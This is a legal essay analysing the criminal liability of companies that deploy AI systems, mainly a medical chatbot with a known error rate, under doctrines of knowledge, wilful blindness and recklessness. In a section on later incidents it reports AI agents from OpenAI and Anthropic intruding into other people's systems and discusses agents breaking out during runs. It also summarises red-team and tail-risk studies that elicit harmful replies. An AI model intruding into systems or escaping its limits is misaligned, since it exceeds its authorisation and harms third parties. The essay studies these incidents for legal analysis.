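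American civil courts have faced a similar question in battery cases. The plaintiff must show that the defendant intended the contact, and knowing that it is substantially certain to happen is enough. In *Shaw v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco* (1997), a lorry driver with lung cancer who had shared a cab with a smoker for years sued the manufacturer of the smoker's cigarettes. A federal court in Maryland rejected the battery claim. The company may well have known that smoke from its products would reach some non-smokers, but the court held that such general knowledge was not an intention to touch any particular one.

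The American Law Institute later adopted a compromise in its *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of civil liability. Under this compromise, substantial certainty should count only if it concerns harm to a particular victim or to someone in a small group of possible victims in a limited area. Neither of the chatbot's deployers fits that description. The clinic's patients are a small local group, but the clinic is not certain that any of them will be harmed. The national service is certain that some of its users will be harmed, but it has millions of them.

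The result would be different if the chatbot gave a harmful answer once in every 100 conversations. The clinic should then expect ten harmful answers a year, and the chance of at least one would be above 99.99%. Its managers would be practically certain that someone in a small group would receive dangerous advice. If injuries were equally certain to follow, a criminal court that borrowed the *Restatement*'s limit could call this knowledge, even though nobody could say which patient would be hurt.

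Writers on corporate liability have tended to place known error rates below knowledge on the scale of criminal intent. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025), which proposes formal measures of what a company knows, gives the example of a self-driving car company whose vision model was certified only on sunny-weather data and had a high error rate in simulated winter conditions. On this account, a company that deploys the model in snow anyway is reckless. If enough cars drove in snow, some error would be practically certain, but the proposed test depends on how reliable the model is, not on how often the company uses it.

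Arkush and Braman (2024) make the bolder argument that prosecutors across the United States could charge fossil fuel companies with every type of homicide short of first-degree murder, including second-degree murder, which some states, such as Colorado, define as knowingly causing death. Deaths caused by climate change are statistical in Simons's sense, because nobody could have identified the victims when the companies sold the fuel. But their argument depends partly on the claim that the companies' conduct was exceptionally egregious. Even if a court accepted it, it would not follow that a careful deployer of a useful chatbot had done anything comparable.

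### One answer or the whole deployment

A criminal charge normally concerns a particular victim. If a patient takes the wrong dose on an AI system's advice and dies, the prosecution must connect the managers' conduct with her death. It would naturally look to the answer she received, but the managers had every reason to expect that answer to be safe.

This works well for people who take many small risks one at a time. Someone who drives to work for 40 years decides anew each morning to drive, and an accident on any given morning is very unlikely. If the driver eventually hits a cyclist, it would be strange to say they had known it would happen, even if the lifetime risk was substantial.

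The chatbot's managers are in a different position because they do not decide anything when Mrs Adams asks her question. Their one decision to launch may cover millions of conversations, and when they make it, they can foresee that harm to somebody is practically certain. Assessing their knowledge separately for each conversation treats that one decision as if it were many.

This is a good reason to look at more than one answer, but it does not settle how many. The owner of a building site also makes a single decision to build. If managers review the service regularly, each decision to continue covers only the time until the next review. The table shows how much certainty in the national service's case depends on the length of that period.

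| Period covered by the decision | Conversations | Expected harmful answers | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| One conversation | 1 | 0.00001 | 0.001% |
| One day | 27,400 | 0.27 | 24% |
| One week | 192,000 | 1.9 | 85% |
| One month | 833,000 | 8.3 | 99.98% |
| One year | 10 million | 100 | Practically 100% |

Managers who renewed the service once a year would always be practically certain of harm, but managers who met every morning to renew it for a day never would be. It seems absurd for a murder charge to depend on how often managers meet, particularly as frequent reviews are good practice. A court could avoid this by treating the daily decisions as one continuing course of conduct, but it would then have to explain why the 40-year commuter's decisions are not one as well.

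Perhaps the best available answer is to use the period the managers had in view. If a board approves a one-year contract after reading a forecast of harm for that year, it is fair to judge the board on that forecast. A company could still try to protect itself by splitting its approvals into short periods, but evidence that it did so for that purpose would show that it had the longer period in mind.

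### Victims nobody can name

The managers' inability to tell who will be hurt is a weak defense against a finding of knowledge. The Berlin racing driver could not tell either, and the court still found intention. Under the Model Penal Code, a defendant who meant or expected to harm one person but harmed another is also treated as if the actual victim had been the expected one.

The national service is certain that some patient will be harmed, but not that any particular patient will be, since each runs only a tiny risk. Some philosophers think this matters morally, because every patient might reasonably accept that risk in return for quick advice, whereas nobody would agree to be the one who gets the wrong dose.

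But the spread of risk cannot be the whole explanation. Imagine a poisoner who puts cyanide in one bottle of painkillers and returns it to a warehouse that holds 100,000 identical bottles. A customer who buys one of them has a one in 100,000 chance of getting the cyanide, the same as the chance of a harmful answer in one conversation with the chatbot. The poisoner still knows that someone will probably die, and if the bottle is practically certain to be used before anyone notices, the death is a knowing killing under any reading of the Code. (The poisoner very likely wants a death too, but suppose the aim is only to ruin the manufacturer.)

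If the managers knew that the answer to Mrs Adams would be wrong, they could withhold it without affecting any other patient. Because they know only the rate, they can prevent the error for certain only by switching off the chatbot, which would also deprive patients of 99,999 acceptable answers for each harmful one. The poisoner could have prevented the death by leaving one bottle alone. Individualised knowledge is usually so damning because it lets a person avoid the harm with little disruption. For the same reason, it matters whether a deployer has found a pattern in its errors, as with the infants' heart drug, since it can then block the dangerous questions and keep answering the rest.

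### Equal risk on a larger scale

Each patient of the national service faces the same risk as a patient of the clinic. If the clinic's managers do nothing seriously wrong by offering the chatbot, it is hard to see how the national service's managers become knowing wrongdoers by offering it to more people.

Suppose 10,000 small clinics each hold 1,000 conversations a year. Together they will produce about 100 harmful answers, but each clinic has only about a 1% chance of producing even one, so no clinic's manager is practically certain of harm. If the clinics merge, the new management is practically certain of harm, even though the total harm and the danger to each patient are unchanged. A rule based on aggregate certainty would penalize the merger. It would also reward a large company for splitting its service among thousands of subsidiaries, provided that nobody overseeing them all could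 be charged for the combined harm.

One reply is that knowledge is just a fact about what a person believes, and the merged management does know something the separate managers did not, just as an insurance company knows roughly how many of its customers' houses will burn down. That is true, but it shows only that the management has the belief. The law punishes people heavily for acting with knowledge because they are usually much more culpable, and the merger gives no reason to think these managers are more culpable.

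A better reply is that scale changes what an operator can do about the errors. Suppose a thorough investigation into their causes would cost $1 million and prevent a year's harmful answers. That is $100 million per harmful answer prevented for the clinic, which expects one in a century, and $10,000 for the national service. The national service also sees enough errors to find a pattern if there is one. It would be much more blameworthy than the clinic if it did nothing.

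This is a real difference in culpability, and it comes from scale, but it concerns what precautions the managers should have taken, which is a matter for recklessness and negligence. If the national service spent the money, found nothing it could fix and kept the chatbot running because patients were better off with it, its managers would be just as certain of future harm as before, but it would be odd to call them just as guilty.

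### Carmakers and vaccines

The argument from aggregate certainty appears to apply too broadly. Around 40,000 people die on American roads each year, so every large carmaker can be practically certain that some of its new cars will be involved in deaths. If that certainty were enough to establish knowledge, the directors of all these companies would count as knowingly killing people.

Carmakers can reasonably answer that most crashes result from how people drive. A carmaker that sells a sound car supplies the opportunity for a death, but the law is usually reluctant to say that a supplier caused what a drunken customer did. The chatbot's deployer can't rely on this answer to the same extent, because the wrong dose comes from the chatbot and a patient who follows the advice is using the service as intended. In this respect the chatbot is more like a car whose brakes occasionally fail.

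Vaccines are a harder case because the product itself does the harm. In the 1980s and 1990s, the oral polio vaccine, which contains a weakened live virus, paralysed about eight people a year in the United States, or roughly one for every 2.4 million doses. At that rate, the chance of at least one case in a year is above 99.9%. Health officials knew this and kept recommending the vaccine. The country replaced it in 2000 with an injected vaccine that cannot cause polio. On the aggregate view, those officials knowingly paralysed about eight people a year, and a prosecutor could have charged them with knowingly causing serious injury.

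Supporters of the aggregate view can accept that the officials knew but say they were justified, because the vaccine prevented far more paralysis than it caused. This seems right as a moral judgement. But knowledge is then little help in telling the guilty from the innocent, since both knew and only the justification differs.

Suppose the managers of a medicine factory know that their filling machine leaves a lethal contaminant in one bottle in 100,000, and they ship 10 million bottles to save the cost of a new machine. Many people would call this knowing killing, and a prosecutor would have a fair chance of persuading a jury. Yet the managers are no more certain than the polio officials that someone will be harmed. The managers seem much worse because they could have bought another machine and had no good reason not to.

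## When awareness of a risk becomes knowledge: tests, earlier incidents and avoided inquiry

So far the managers have admitted what they knew. Real defendants may deny it, and a prosecutor then has to prove their state of mind from test reports, memos, earlier incidents and sometimes their efforts to avoid finding out.

### Test reports and memos

The most damaging documents are usually the company's own. OpenAI has published how often GPT-6 Astra drew serious flags, so it could hardly claim in court that it thought the model never misbehaved. An internal memo can be worse, because it often has a date and a named recipient. If the clinic's safety officer writes "expect one dangerous answer per 100,000" and the manager replies "fine, launch Monday", a prosecutor can prove the manager's awareness of the risk from that exchange alone.

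A published report is weaker evidence against a deployer that merely bought the model. It shows that the manager could have known the rate, but knowledge depends on whether the manager actually read and believed it. (Whether a company knows everything its various employees have read is a separate problem.)

What the testers counted as a failure also matters. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) forecasts failures after deployment under three definitions. The strictest counts only harmful replies, a wider one adds any reply that was not a refusal, and the widest adds gibberish. A manager who has read a failure rate based on the widest definition has a forecast of bad output, much of which may injure nobody.

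The published accounts of OpenAI's incident are good evidence of what the company has known about its agents since it investigated, but much weaker evidence of what anyone believed beforehand, unless they quote earlier warnings. At a Senate hearing on the 2026 intrusions, the law professor Paul Ohm suggested replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in those accounts. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes him as saying that the result "would read like a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt". But the substitution adds a human being who knew about the break-in while it was happening, which is what a prosecutor lacks.

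### What a clean test leaves open

If testers find no failures in n independent trials, the highest failure rate that is still plausible (the upper 95% limit) is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this formula in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who were reporting operations without complications.

This "rule of three" follows from the formula for small risks. A model with failure rate p passes n trials with probability (1 − p)^n. The limit is the rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

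(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

With no failures in 10,000 trials, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.03%, which allows up to 3,000 harmful answers in the national health service's 10 million conversations a year. The true number may be far smaller, or zero, but the test cannot show that. The medical chatbot, with a failure rate of one in 100,000, would pass such a test about nine times in ten and then give about 100 harmful answers a year. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) puts the chance of passing at 36.8% for a model with ten times that failure rate.

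Even the limit of 3,000 assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Test prompts often come in families of near-copies, and a model that handles one copy well will probably handle the others. If the 10,000 prompts came in families of 25 with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each family, Kaur's correction would reduce them to about 2,900 independent trials, and the limit would rise to roughly 10,000 harmful answers a year. Unrepresentative prompts are a worse problem, because a clean result on questions that patients never ask sets no limit on errors in real use.

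Testing each request only once can also understate the risk. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to several small models. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of them harmfully when it gave its most likely reply. When the researchers sampled 10,000 replies to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful reply.

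In court, a clean test mostly helps the defence, since it suggests that the managers honestly thought the chatbot was safe. A prosecutor could call a statistician to explain the 3,000, but that figure is only what the test failed to rule out, and a manager who understands it still doesn't know that even one patient will be hurt. The evidence against the managers would be stronger if the company's own statistician had explained the limit to them and they had then announced that testing had found the service free of risk, because that would show they understood the danger and didn't want others to.

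### After the second incident

A failure in real use seems to be much stronger proof. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, argued in October 2026 that AI companies could no longer deny knowing that their agents might break into other people's systems. As Johnson reports, Kajunju thinks only the first company to have such an incident could say it didn't know its agents could do this. After a second, third or fourth incident, he would regard another as "at a minimum knowing".

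Kajunju is right that one incident can settle whether an agent is capable of something. After a break-in, a company can't honestly call another one unimaginable. Kaur similarly argues that one harmful output that testers can reproduce shows that the model can produce it, while no number of clean runs could have shown that it couldn't.

But knowing that something can happen is different from knowing that it will. Suppose an agent has broken out once in 100,000 runs. The best estimate of the rate is one in 100,000, but a single event is little evidence, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.03 to 5.6 per 100,000. After four break-outs in 400,000 runs, the best estimate is the same, and the plausible range has narrowed to about 0.3 to 2.6 per 100,000. The company now knows the risk much more precisely, yet its staff still have every reason to expect no break-out on the next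 run.

Repeated failures can turn awareness of a risk into knowledge when they are frequent under conditions that the company recognises. If each of the last 20 runs with a particular network setting ended in a break-in, an engineer who starts another run with that setting is practically certain that it will end in one too. Kajunju counts the incidents but leaves out the number of uneventful runs. Without it, four incidents could mean either near-certainty or a very small risk.

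It also assumes that every company knows what any one company has learned. A company that reads about a rival's incident learns something about agents in general, but its own agents have different training and safeguards. The news does give it a strong reason to investigate them. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) reports that Anthropic searched its own transcripts in response to OpenAI's disclosure and found three intrusions, and that two of the three victims had not noticed anything. A company that read the same news and did nothing would have a harder time explaining why it had not investigated.

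*People v. Knoller* (2007), a California case, shows how a long series of incidents can prove awareness of a risk. Marjorie Knoller kept two very large dogs that killed a neighbour in the hallway of her apartment building. According to Just Security, the dogs had been out of control or had threatened people or other dogs in about 30 earlier incidents, and Knoller had ignored advice to muzzle them. The trial judge thought second-degree murder required her to have known of a high probability of death, but the California Supreme Court required only awareness that she was endangering life. The earlier incidents were powerful evidence of that awareness, and the prosecution did not have to show that she knew the next walk would end in an attack.

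Kajunju's argument therefore works best against a company that denies it was aware of the risk. For an offence that requires knowledge, the prosecutor would still have to present evidence of how likely another incident was, or persuade the court to consider a long period of use as a whole.

### *Walters v. OpenAI*

A Georgia court considered general awareness of errors in a civil defamation case. In May 2023 a journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit brought by a gun-rights group. ChatGPT first replied that it could not open the link, but after further attempts it produced a summary in which the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzling the group's money. The real lawsuit contained no such accusation. Riehl found within an hour and a half that the summary was false, and Walters sued.

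Walters was a public figure, so he had to prove actual malice under American law. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C.* (2025) explains that this required clear and convincing evidence that OpenAI knew the statements were false or was aware that they probably were. Walters thought OpenAI's own warnings about errors helped his case. In a brief quoted in Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025), he compared the company to a neighbourhood gossip who says, "I don't know if this is true or not, but …"

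Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, finding no evidence that anyone there could have known that the answer Riehl received would probably be false. *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025), an article from the American think tank AEI, quotes her as requiring awareness about "the specific challenged output itself", so knowing that ChatGPT sometimes made things up was not enough.

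Walters also argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a product it knew would make mistakes. The judge replied that no case had found a publisher negligent "merely because it knows it can make a mistake" (quoted in Goldman, *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*). Treating that knowledge as negligence would have made OpenAI liable for every error, however careful it had been.

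The court's reasoning is less convincing where it treats OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors as evidence against actual malice. Goldman reads the opinion as implying that such efforts rule out actual malice altogether. The efforts are relevant to whether OpenAI was careful, but a company can spend heavily on accuracy and still know that a particular statement is false, for instance because the person it concerns has written to say so.

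The facts were also unusually favourable to OpenAI. As Tedone (2026) points out in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, the false statement reached one reader, who had seen the warnings and rejected the statement before acting on it. Walters admitted that it had done him no harm, and he did not rebut OpenAI's expert. The judge gave three independent reasons for her decision, so the passage on actual malice was not necessary to the result.

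The ruling would still help the defence in a criminal case. When an offence requires knowledge of a circumstance, such as that a piece of medical advice is wrong, *Walters* supports asking what the defendant knew about that advice. The prosecutor must also prove that knowledge beyond reasonable doubt, a higher standard than clear and convincing evidence.

The ruling is a much poorer guide to recklessness. American defamation law protects speakers who have only slight doubts about their facts, because otherwise people might be afraid to criticise public figures. Liability therefore depends on whether the defendant thought the statement was probably false. Recklessness under the Model Penal Code has no such threshold, and a risk far below 50% can be substantial if the possible harm is death and there is little reason to run it. No one asked Judge Cason whether OpenAI was practically certain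 that ChatGPT would defame somebody over millions of conversations, so *Walters* also does not settle the dispute about aggregate knowledge.

Warnings also work differently when the harm is physical. Riehl doubted the false summary, so it did not damage Walters's reputation. But a patient who has clicked past a disclaimer can still take the wrong dose, and the disclaimer is then evidence that the company foresaw errors.

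### Refusing to look

If a manager suspects something is badly wrong and decides not to find out, many courts treat this as knowledge under the doctrine of wilful blindness. The leading American statement of the doctrine comes from the Supreme Court's decision in *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S. A.* (2011).

Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, wanted to supply fryers for the American market. It bought a successful French model in Hong Kong, where it carried no US patent markings, and copied everything except the cosmetic features. It then hired a lawyer to check whether it could sell the fryer, without saying that it was a copy. The lawyer failed to find the French company's patent. When that company sued, Pentalpha said it hadn't known about the patent.

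The case was civil, but the Court took its test from criminal law. A defendant is wilfully blind if it believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and takes deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. The lower court had accepted "deliberate indifference" to a "known risk", but the Supreme Court said this was not enough. Pentalpha still lost, because the justices could think of no reason for withholding information from the lawyer except to prepare a claim of "plausible deniability".

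Under this standard, a company that never tests its chatbot is not wilfully blind. It may be careless, or reckless if it realises that the errors could be serious. The case is different if an engineer tells the manager that nearly all of the first few dozen answers about an infant heart drug gave doses ten times too high, and the manager cancels the full test so that nobody can record the result. The manager then believes the fault is probably there and has acted to avoid confirming it. Telling an outside tester to leave out questions about that drug would be close to what Pentalpha did to its lawyer.

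The Model Penal Code's version is broader in that it does not require deliberate avoidance. It treats awareness of a high probability that a fact exists as knowledge of the fact, unless the person actually believes otherwise. Both versions cover only existing facts, which limits their use against AI deployers. The chatbot's fault with the heart drug and its overall error rate are existing facts, but whether it will give Mrs Adams a wrong answer next month is not. Even a successful wilful blindness argument therefore treats the manager as knowing roughly what an honest tester would have known. If the test would have revealed the heart-drug fault, that is a serious matter. If it would have revealed scattered errors at a rate of one in 100,000, the prosecutor has established only knowledge of the rate and must still argue that this is enough.

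Justice Kennedy dissented in *Global-Tech*, objecting that wilful blindness is not knowledge and that judges should not widen a statute by analogy. He also remarked that the law "often permits probabilistic judgments to count as knowledge". Supporters of the aggregate view could cite this to show that knowledge leaves room for some doubt. But Kennedy was discussing inferences about whether something is true, so his remark does not help decide whether to assess knowledge over one conversation or a year of them.

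### Whether ignorance pays

If test reports can prove knowledge, companies may decide it is legally safer not to test. Suppose two clinics use the same chatbot. One commissions a thorough study, finds the fault with the heart drug and leaves it in place while waiting for a cheap repair. The other never tests the chatbot. If an infant dies at each clinic, the first clinic's managers could face a charge that requires knowledge, while the second's would probably face at most a negligence charge, although they did less to protect their patients.

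Wilful blindness only partly addresses avoided testing, because it covers only managers who already suspected the fault. Someone who avoids testing early enough may never suspect it. Recklessness offences cover more of these cases, because everyone who deploys a language model knows that it sometimes errs, and launching a medical service without checking how often may itself be an unjustifiable risk. Negligence offences cover still more, but they punish people for what they failed to notice.

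A record of testing can also protect the people who made it. Cohen and colleagues, who advise companies on hacking law, recommend documenting every decision about an AI system's safeguards before making it, and say that a documented risk analysis can be an effective defence to a charge of recklessness. In *Walters*, OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors counted strongly in its favour. But the same records can also help to convict a defendant. A memo showing that people knew of a feasible repair and rejected it to save $20,000 would be especially damaging to the defence.

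The incentive to stay ignorant is probably weaker than it first appears. When a test finds only scattered errors, the result adds little to the case for knowledge, because a prosecutor would still face the difficulties of the aggregate view. When it finds a pattern, the managers' legal exposure grows, but they can usually end it by blocking the dangerous questions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents its method as a way for developers to find and patch rare failures before they appear in large-scale use. Testing is also getting cheaper, which makes it harder for a company to cite cost as a reason for not testing. Angell and colleagues sample from a deliberately unsafe version of a model and then correct for the difference, so they can estimate failure probabilities of around one in 10,000 from only 500 samples.

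The worry remains serious where a company expects to find a fault that it cannot afford to fix. If it found the fault, it would have to either withdraw a profitable service or continue with proof of its knowledge on file. A lawyer who thought only about knowledge offences might well advise it not to look.

### Learning after launch

Many deployers will learn of a fault only after the service is running. As with intention, that knowledge is relevant only to what they do afterwards.

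In April 1998 Pentalpha received notice of the first patent lawsuit, and it then sold fryers to two more American retailers. The argument in the Supreme Court was about what Pentalpha had known before that date, when it could still claim ignorance. Each later sale was a new act, committed after the company had been told about the patent.

A hosted chatbot resembles those later sales, because the deployer supplies every new answer and can stop. Suppose a pharmacist writes to the national service that the chatbot is recommending ten times the right dose of the heart drug for infants. One letter might be mistaken, and the managers need some time to check it. If they confirm the fault and still let the chatbot answer those questions, they do so knowing of the fault. A manager who throws such letters away unread after the first few have proved accurate is close to wilful blindness.

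Notice would have mattered in *Walters* too. According to Loeb & Loeb, Walters never asked OpenAI to correct or retract the accusation, which was one reason he could not claim punitive damages. If he had complained and ChatGPT had kept repeating the accusation to other users, OpenAI could no longer have said that nobody there could have known it was false.

The law is less clear when the harm can occur without any further act by the deployer. A developer may have released a model for anyone to download, so that copies are running on computers it does not control. Or the chatbot may have given a mother the wrong dose for a month-long course of medicine, and the managers discover the mistake a day later. Blocking future questions will not help her child. The managers' fault would be failing to warn her, and criminal law generally punishes a failure to act only where there was a legal duty to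 act. The Model Penal Code requires either that the offence itself covers omissions or that some other law imposes the duty.

English law imposes a duty to act on people who have created a danger. In *R v Miller* (1983), a squatter fell asleep with a lit cigarette and woke to find his mattress smouldering. He moved to another room and went back to sleep, and the house caught fire. The House of Lords upheld his conviction for arson. He had started the fire by accident, but once he realised what he had done, he had to take what steps he could to limit the damage, even if that only meant calling the fire brigade.

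The managers who discover Monday's mistake are in much the same position if they have the mother's telephone number. The developer of a downloadable model can do less, because it can publish a warning and a corrected version but cannot make anyone install the correction. Under *Miller*, a defendant must do only what is within its power.

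## Recklessness: which known risks are substantial and unjustified

When a prosecutor can't prove that a deployer knew harm would come, recklessness is the obvious alternative, because it requires only awareness of a risk. It is enough for manslaughter in most American states and for many English offences of injury and damage. (One of the damage offences in the federal hacking statute uses it too.)

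### The four parts of the test

Section 2.02(2)(c) of the *Model Penal Code* defines recklessness in four parts: awareness of the risk, its substantiality, its lack of justification and a gross deviation from law-abiding behaviour. Awareness is a fact about the defendant's mind, but the jury judges the other three for itself, considering the defendant's purpose and the circumstances he knew about. A clinic manager who sincerely considers one harmful answer in 100,000 an excellent record can still be reckless if the jury disagrees.

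In an ordinary recklessness trial, much of the argument is about what the defendant was thinking. A manager who signed off a test report would usually struggle to deny that he knew about the risk. He could still say that he honestly believed another program was catching the harmful answers. That would be a defence even if a technician had switched the other program off without telling him, because someone who thinks a risk has gone is not consciously disregarding it. Without an explanation like this, the dispute moves on to the size of the risk, the reasons for taking it and how badly the manager behaved.

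### English law after *R v G*

Two boys aged 11 and 12 lit newspapers outside a Co-op shop, threw them under a wheelie bin and left, assuming the paper would burn itself out. According to E-Law Resources' *R v G & R*, the fire spread to the shop and caused more than £1 million in damage. At the time, English courts could find people reckless for giving no thought to a risk that would have been obvious to an ordinary person. In 2003 the House of Lords abandoned that rule and quashed the boys' convictions. A defendant is now reckless only if he was aware of the risk and it was unreasonable to take it in the circumstances known to him.

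This test doesn't require a "substantial" risk or a "gross deviation". The Judiciary of England and Wales' *Crown Court Compendium Part I* (2024), which judges use when directing juries, advises that there is "no need to qualify the word 'risk'". An English prosecutor therefore doesn't have to prove that one in 100,000 is a large risk. The size of the risk matters only as one factor in whether it was reasonable to take. On paper this makes English law stricter with deployers than the Code is, although English prosecutors usually charge an unintended death as gross negligence manslaughter, which has a different test.

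A manager who understood the risk from the test report could still be reckless after putting it out of his mind. The Compendium quotes an older ruling that a defendant who appreciated the risk can be reckless "even though he may have suppressed it or driven it out".

English law has not settled whether recklessness requires the risk of a circumstance to be unreasonable, as it does the risk of a result, and this could matter a good deal for AI. In *R v BCZ* (2025), the Court of Appeal quashed a father's conviction for child cruelty for pulling his four-year-old son's ear, because the trial judge had not asked the jury whether the father foresaw that he might cause unnecessary suffering. The prosecution argued that only the risk of a result has to be unreasonable, and the defence argued that the risk of a circumstance does too. The court did not decide the point.

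If Parliament made it an offence to give wrong medical advice recklessly, the wrongness of the advice would be a circumstance. On the prosecution's view, every manager who had read a failure rate would then be reckless, however much good the chatbot did. Courts will probably reject that view. The judgment quotes the Law Commission's 1970 proposal, on which Parliament largely based the criminal damage offence, and that proposal requires the risk to be unreasonable for both circumstances and results.

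The old offence of maliciously inflicting grievous bodily harm raises a similar difficulty. According to guidance from the Judiciary of England and Wales, malice requires that the defendant foresaw some injury, but apparently not that the risk was unjustified. Taken literally, this test would make a careful surgeon malicious, but the offence covers only unlawful injury. Courts would presumably rely on the word "unlawful" to acquit both the surgeon and the operator of a worthwhile chatbot.

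### The skier at Vail

The best-known American discussion of how small a risk can be and still count as substantial comes from a case about a death on a ski slope. In April 1997 Nathan Hall, an 18-year-old lift operator and former ski racer, finished his shift at Vail in Colorado and skied down towards the base. An expert skier who saw him pass estimated Hall's speed at about three times his own. Hall was leaning back with his arms out for balance, bouncing from bump to bump. He flew off a knoll, saw people below him and could not stop. His ski broke the thickest part of Allen Cobb's skull, and Cobb died.

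In *People v. Hall* (2000), the Colorado Supreme Court held that a risk can be substantial even if the chance of harm is "well below fifty percent", provided that the harm is grave enough. It sent Hall to trial for reckless manslaughter after two lower courts had thrown out the charge, the second because it thought a risk of death was substantial only if death was more likely than not. Someone who loads one chamber of a revolver, points it at another person's head and pulls the trigger takes a substantial risk, although the chance of death is only one in six. A high chance of a very minor harm probably isn't a substantial risk.

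The court set no minimum, but a one in six chance is about 17,000 times as high as one in 100,000. Most of the medical chatbot's harmful answers also won't kill anyone. If one in 1,000 of them is fatal, a single conversation carries a one in 100 million chance of death. That is close to the chance of a death per mile driven on American roads, and people don't generally consider driving an ordinary mile reckless.

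Hall's lawyers had a similar statistic. A detective with eleven years' experience in the county knew of only two other fatal collisions between skiers on the mountain, over what must have been millions of descents. But the court refused to treat what Hall did as simply skiing. It pointed out that driving a truck is not especially dangerous, whereas driving one with failing brakes on a highway is. The low average for all skiers was therefore weak evidence of the risk of a descent like Hall's. A court may give the same answer to a deployer that relies on a low average but whose own service lacked some ordinary safeguard.

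A prosecutor could also argue that the managers of the national health service authorised 10 million conversations, so harm over the year is almost certain. Considering the whole deployment is less troubling for recklessness than for knowledge, because a jury that counts a year's injuries must also count the year's benefits. On this approach, the officials who recommended the oral polio vaccine took a substantial risk but weren't reckless if its benefits justified that risk. When 10,000 small clinics merge, the expected harm and the expected benefit grow together, so the merger alone doesn't make anyone reckless.

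*Crime and Culpability* (Larry Alexander, Kimberly Kessler Ferzan and Stephen Morse, 2009) argues that whether a risk is substantial is not a separate question from whether it is justified. This view fits cases in which someone takes a tiny risk for no good reason. A manager who turns off a dose check that costs nothing to run, because he is annoyed with the engineer who wrote it, adds very little danger to any one conversation, yet few people would excuse him on that ground. But the word "substantial" is in the statutes, and judges are reluctant to treat a word as having no effect. The word also keeps prosecutors from charging people over the trivial risks of everyday life.

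Hall's trial ended less severely than the Supreme Court's ruling might suggest. Pique Newsmagazine's *Ski industry takes note of conviction* reports that a jury entirely of skiers and snowboarders declined to convict him of manslaughter, which carried up to 16 years, and found him guilty of criminally negligent homicide. He received 90 days in jail and three years' probation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Court Backs Conviction in Skier-Collision Killing*. The Colorado Court of Appeals upheld the conviction in *People v. Hall* (2002). Jurors don't give reasons, but the verdict would make sense if they doubted that an 18-year-old enjoying his last run of the season had really thought about the risk of killing someone. Jurors would be unlikely to have the same doubt about a board that had discussed a failure rate.

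### If nobody has died yet

In *Hall*, the court said that a defendant need not endanger any specific individual. That helps a prosecutor once there is a victim, but Colorado law is quite different when there isn't one.

Isidore Griego had seven earlier arrests for drunk driving when police caught him drunk at the wheel twice more. He hurt no one either time. Prosecutors accused him of attempting to recklessly kill "any and all members of the public in his vicinity". In *People v. Griego* (2018), a majority of the Colorado Supreme Court held that attempted reckless manslaughter requires a risk to an actual, discernible person. Otherwise, it said, prosecutors could charge almost any drunk driver, and even many speeding drivers, with a serious felony.

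By the same reasoning, managers who launch a badly flawed chatbot that happens to injure nobody have not attempted manslaughter in Colorado. Punishing them would require an offence that criminalises creating the risk.

### All patients, or patients in crisis

The figure of one in 100,000 is an average over everyone who uses the medical chatbot. If 10,000 of the national service's 10 million conversations each year were with people in crisis, for instance after an overdose, and these people received 60 of the 100 harmful answers, their risk would be about one in 170 and everyone else's about one in 250,000. The average and the crisis figure would both be correct, so if a patient died after asking what to do about an overdose, the prosecution would cite one in 170 and the defence would cite one in 100,000.

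Statisticians call the group used to calculate a rate the reference class. The choice of class can decide whether a risk looks substantial, and it is not obvious from the facts of the case which class to use. A prosecutor could keep narrowing the class, for example to people in crisis who asked about paracetamol late at night in particular words, until it contained only the victim and the risk was 100%.

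The legal scholar Eric Johnson addresses the general problem behind this in *Knowledge, Risk, and Wrongdoing* (2011). Courts regularly say that a jury must measure the risk objectively, but jurors who took every fact into account would find that any harm that happened had been certain to happen. Some theorists conclude that objective probability is an illusion. Others would ask how likely the harm would have looked to a reasonable person. That requires deciding which facts the reasonable person knows, and Johnson agrees with critics that there is no principled way to decide.

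Johnson finds a better answer in the Code's phrase "circumstances known to him". On his reading, jurors should work out the probability only from facts the defendant knew. That also excludes the defendant's mistaken beliefs, since nobody can know something false. Johnson traces the phrase to Oliver Wendell Holmes, who as a Massachusetts judge in 1884 upheld the manslaughter conviction of a doctor whose patient died after three days in flannels soaked in kerosene. Holmes judged the danger from what the doctor knew he was doing, regardless of his hope of a cure.

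In the chatbot case, this approach stops either side from choosing the group that suits it. The prosecution can't use features of the victim's conversation that no one had linked to errors before launch, and the defence can't rely on the average if the managers had seen the figures for patients in crisis. If the managers had seen only the average but knew that patients in crisis used the service and that similar chatbots handled them poorly, the jury should put the risk above the average, although it would have no exact figure.

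However, no manager sees the overdose message when it arrives. At launch, managers know that some messages of this kind will come and roughly how often the chatbot will answer them badly. The conduct to judge is therefore their decision to let the chatbot answer people in crisis. This specific description is consistent with *Hall*, where the court looked at how Hall was skiing, not at skiing in general.

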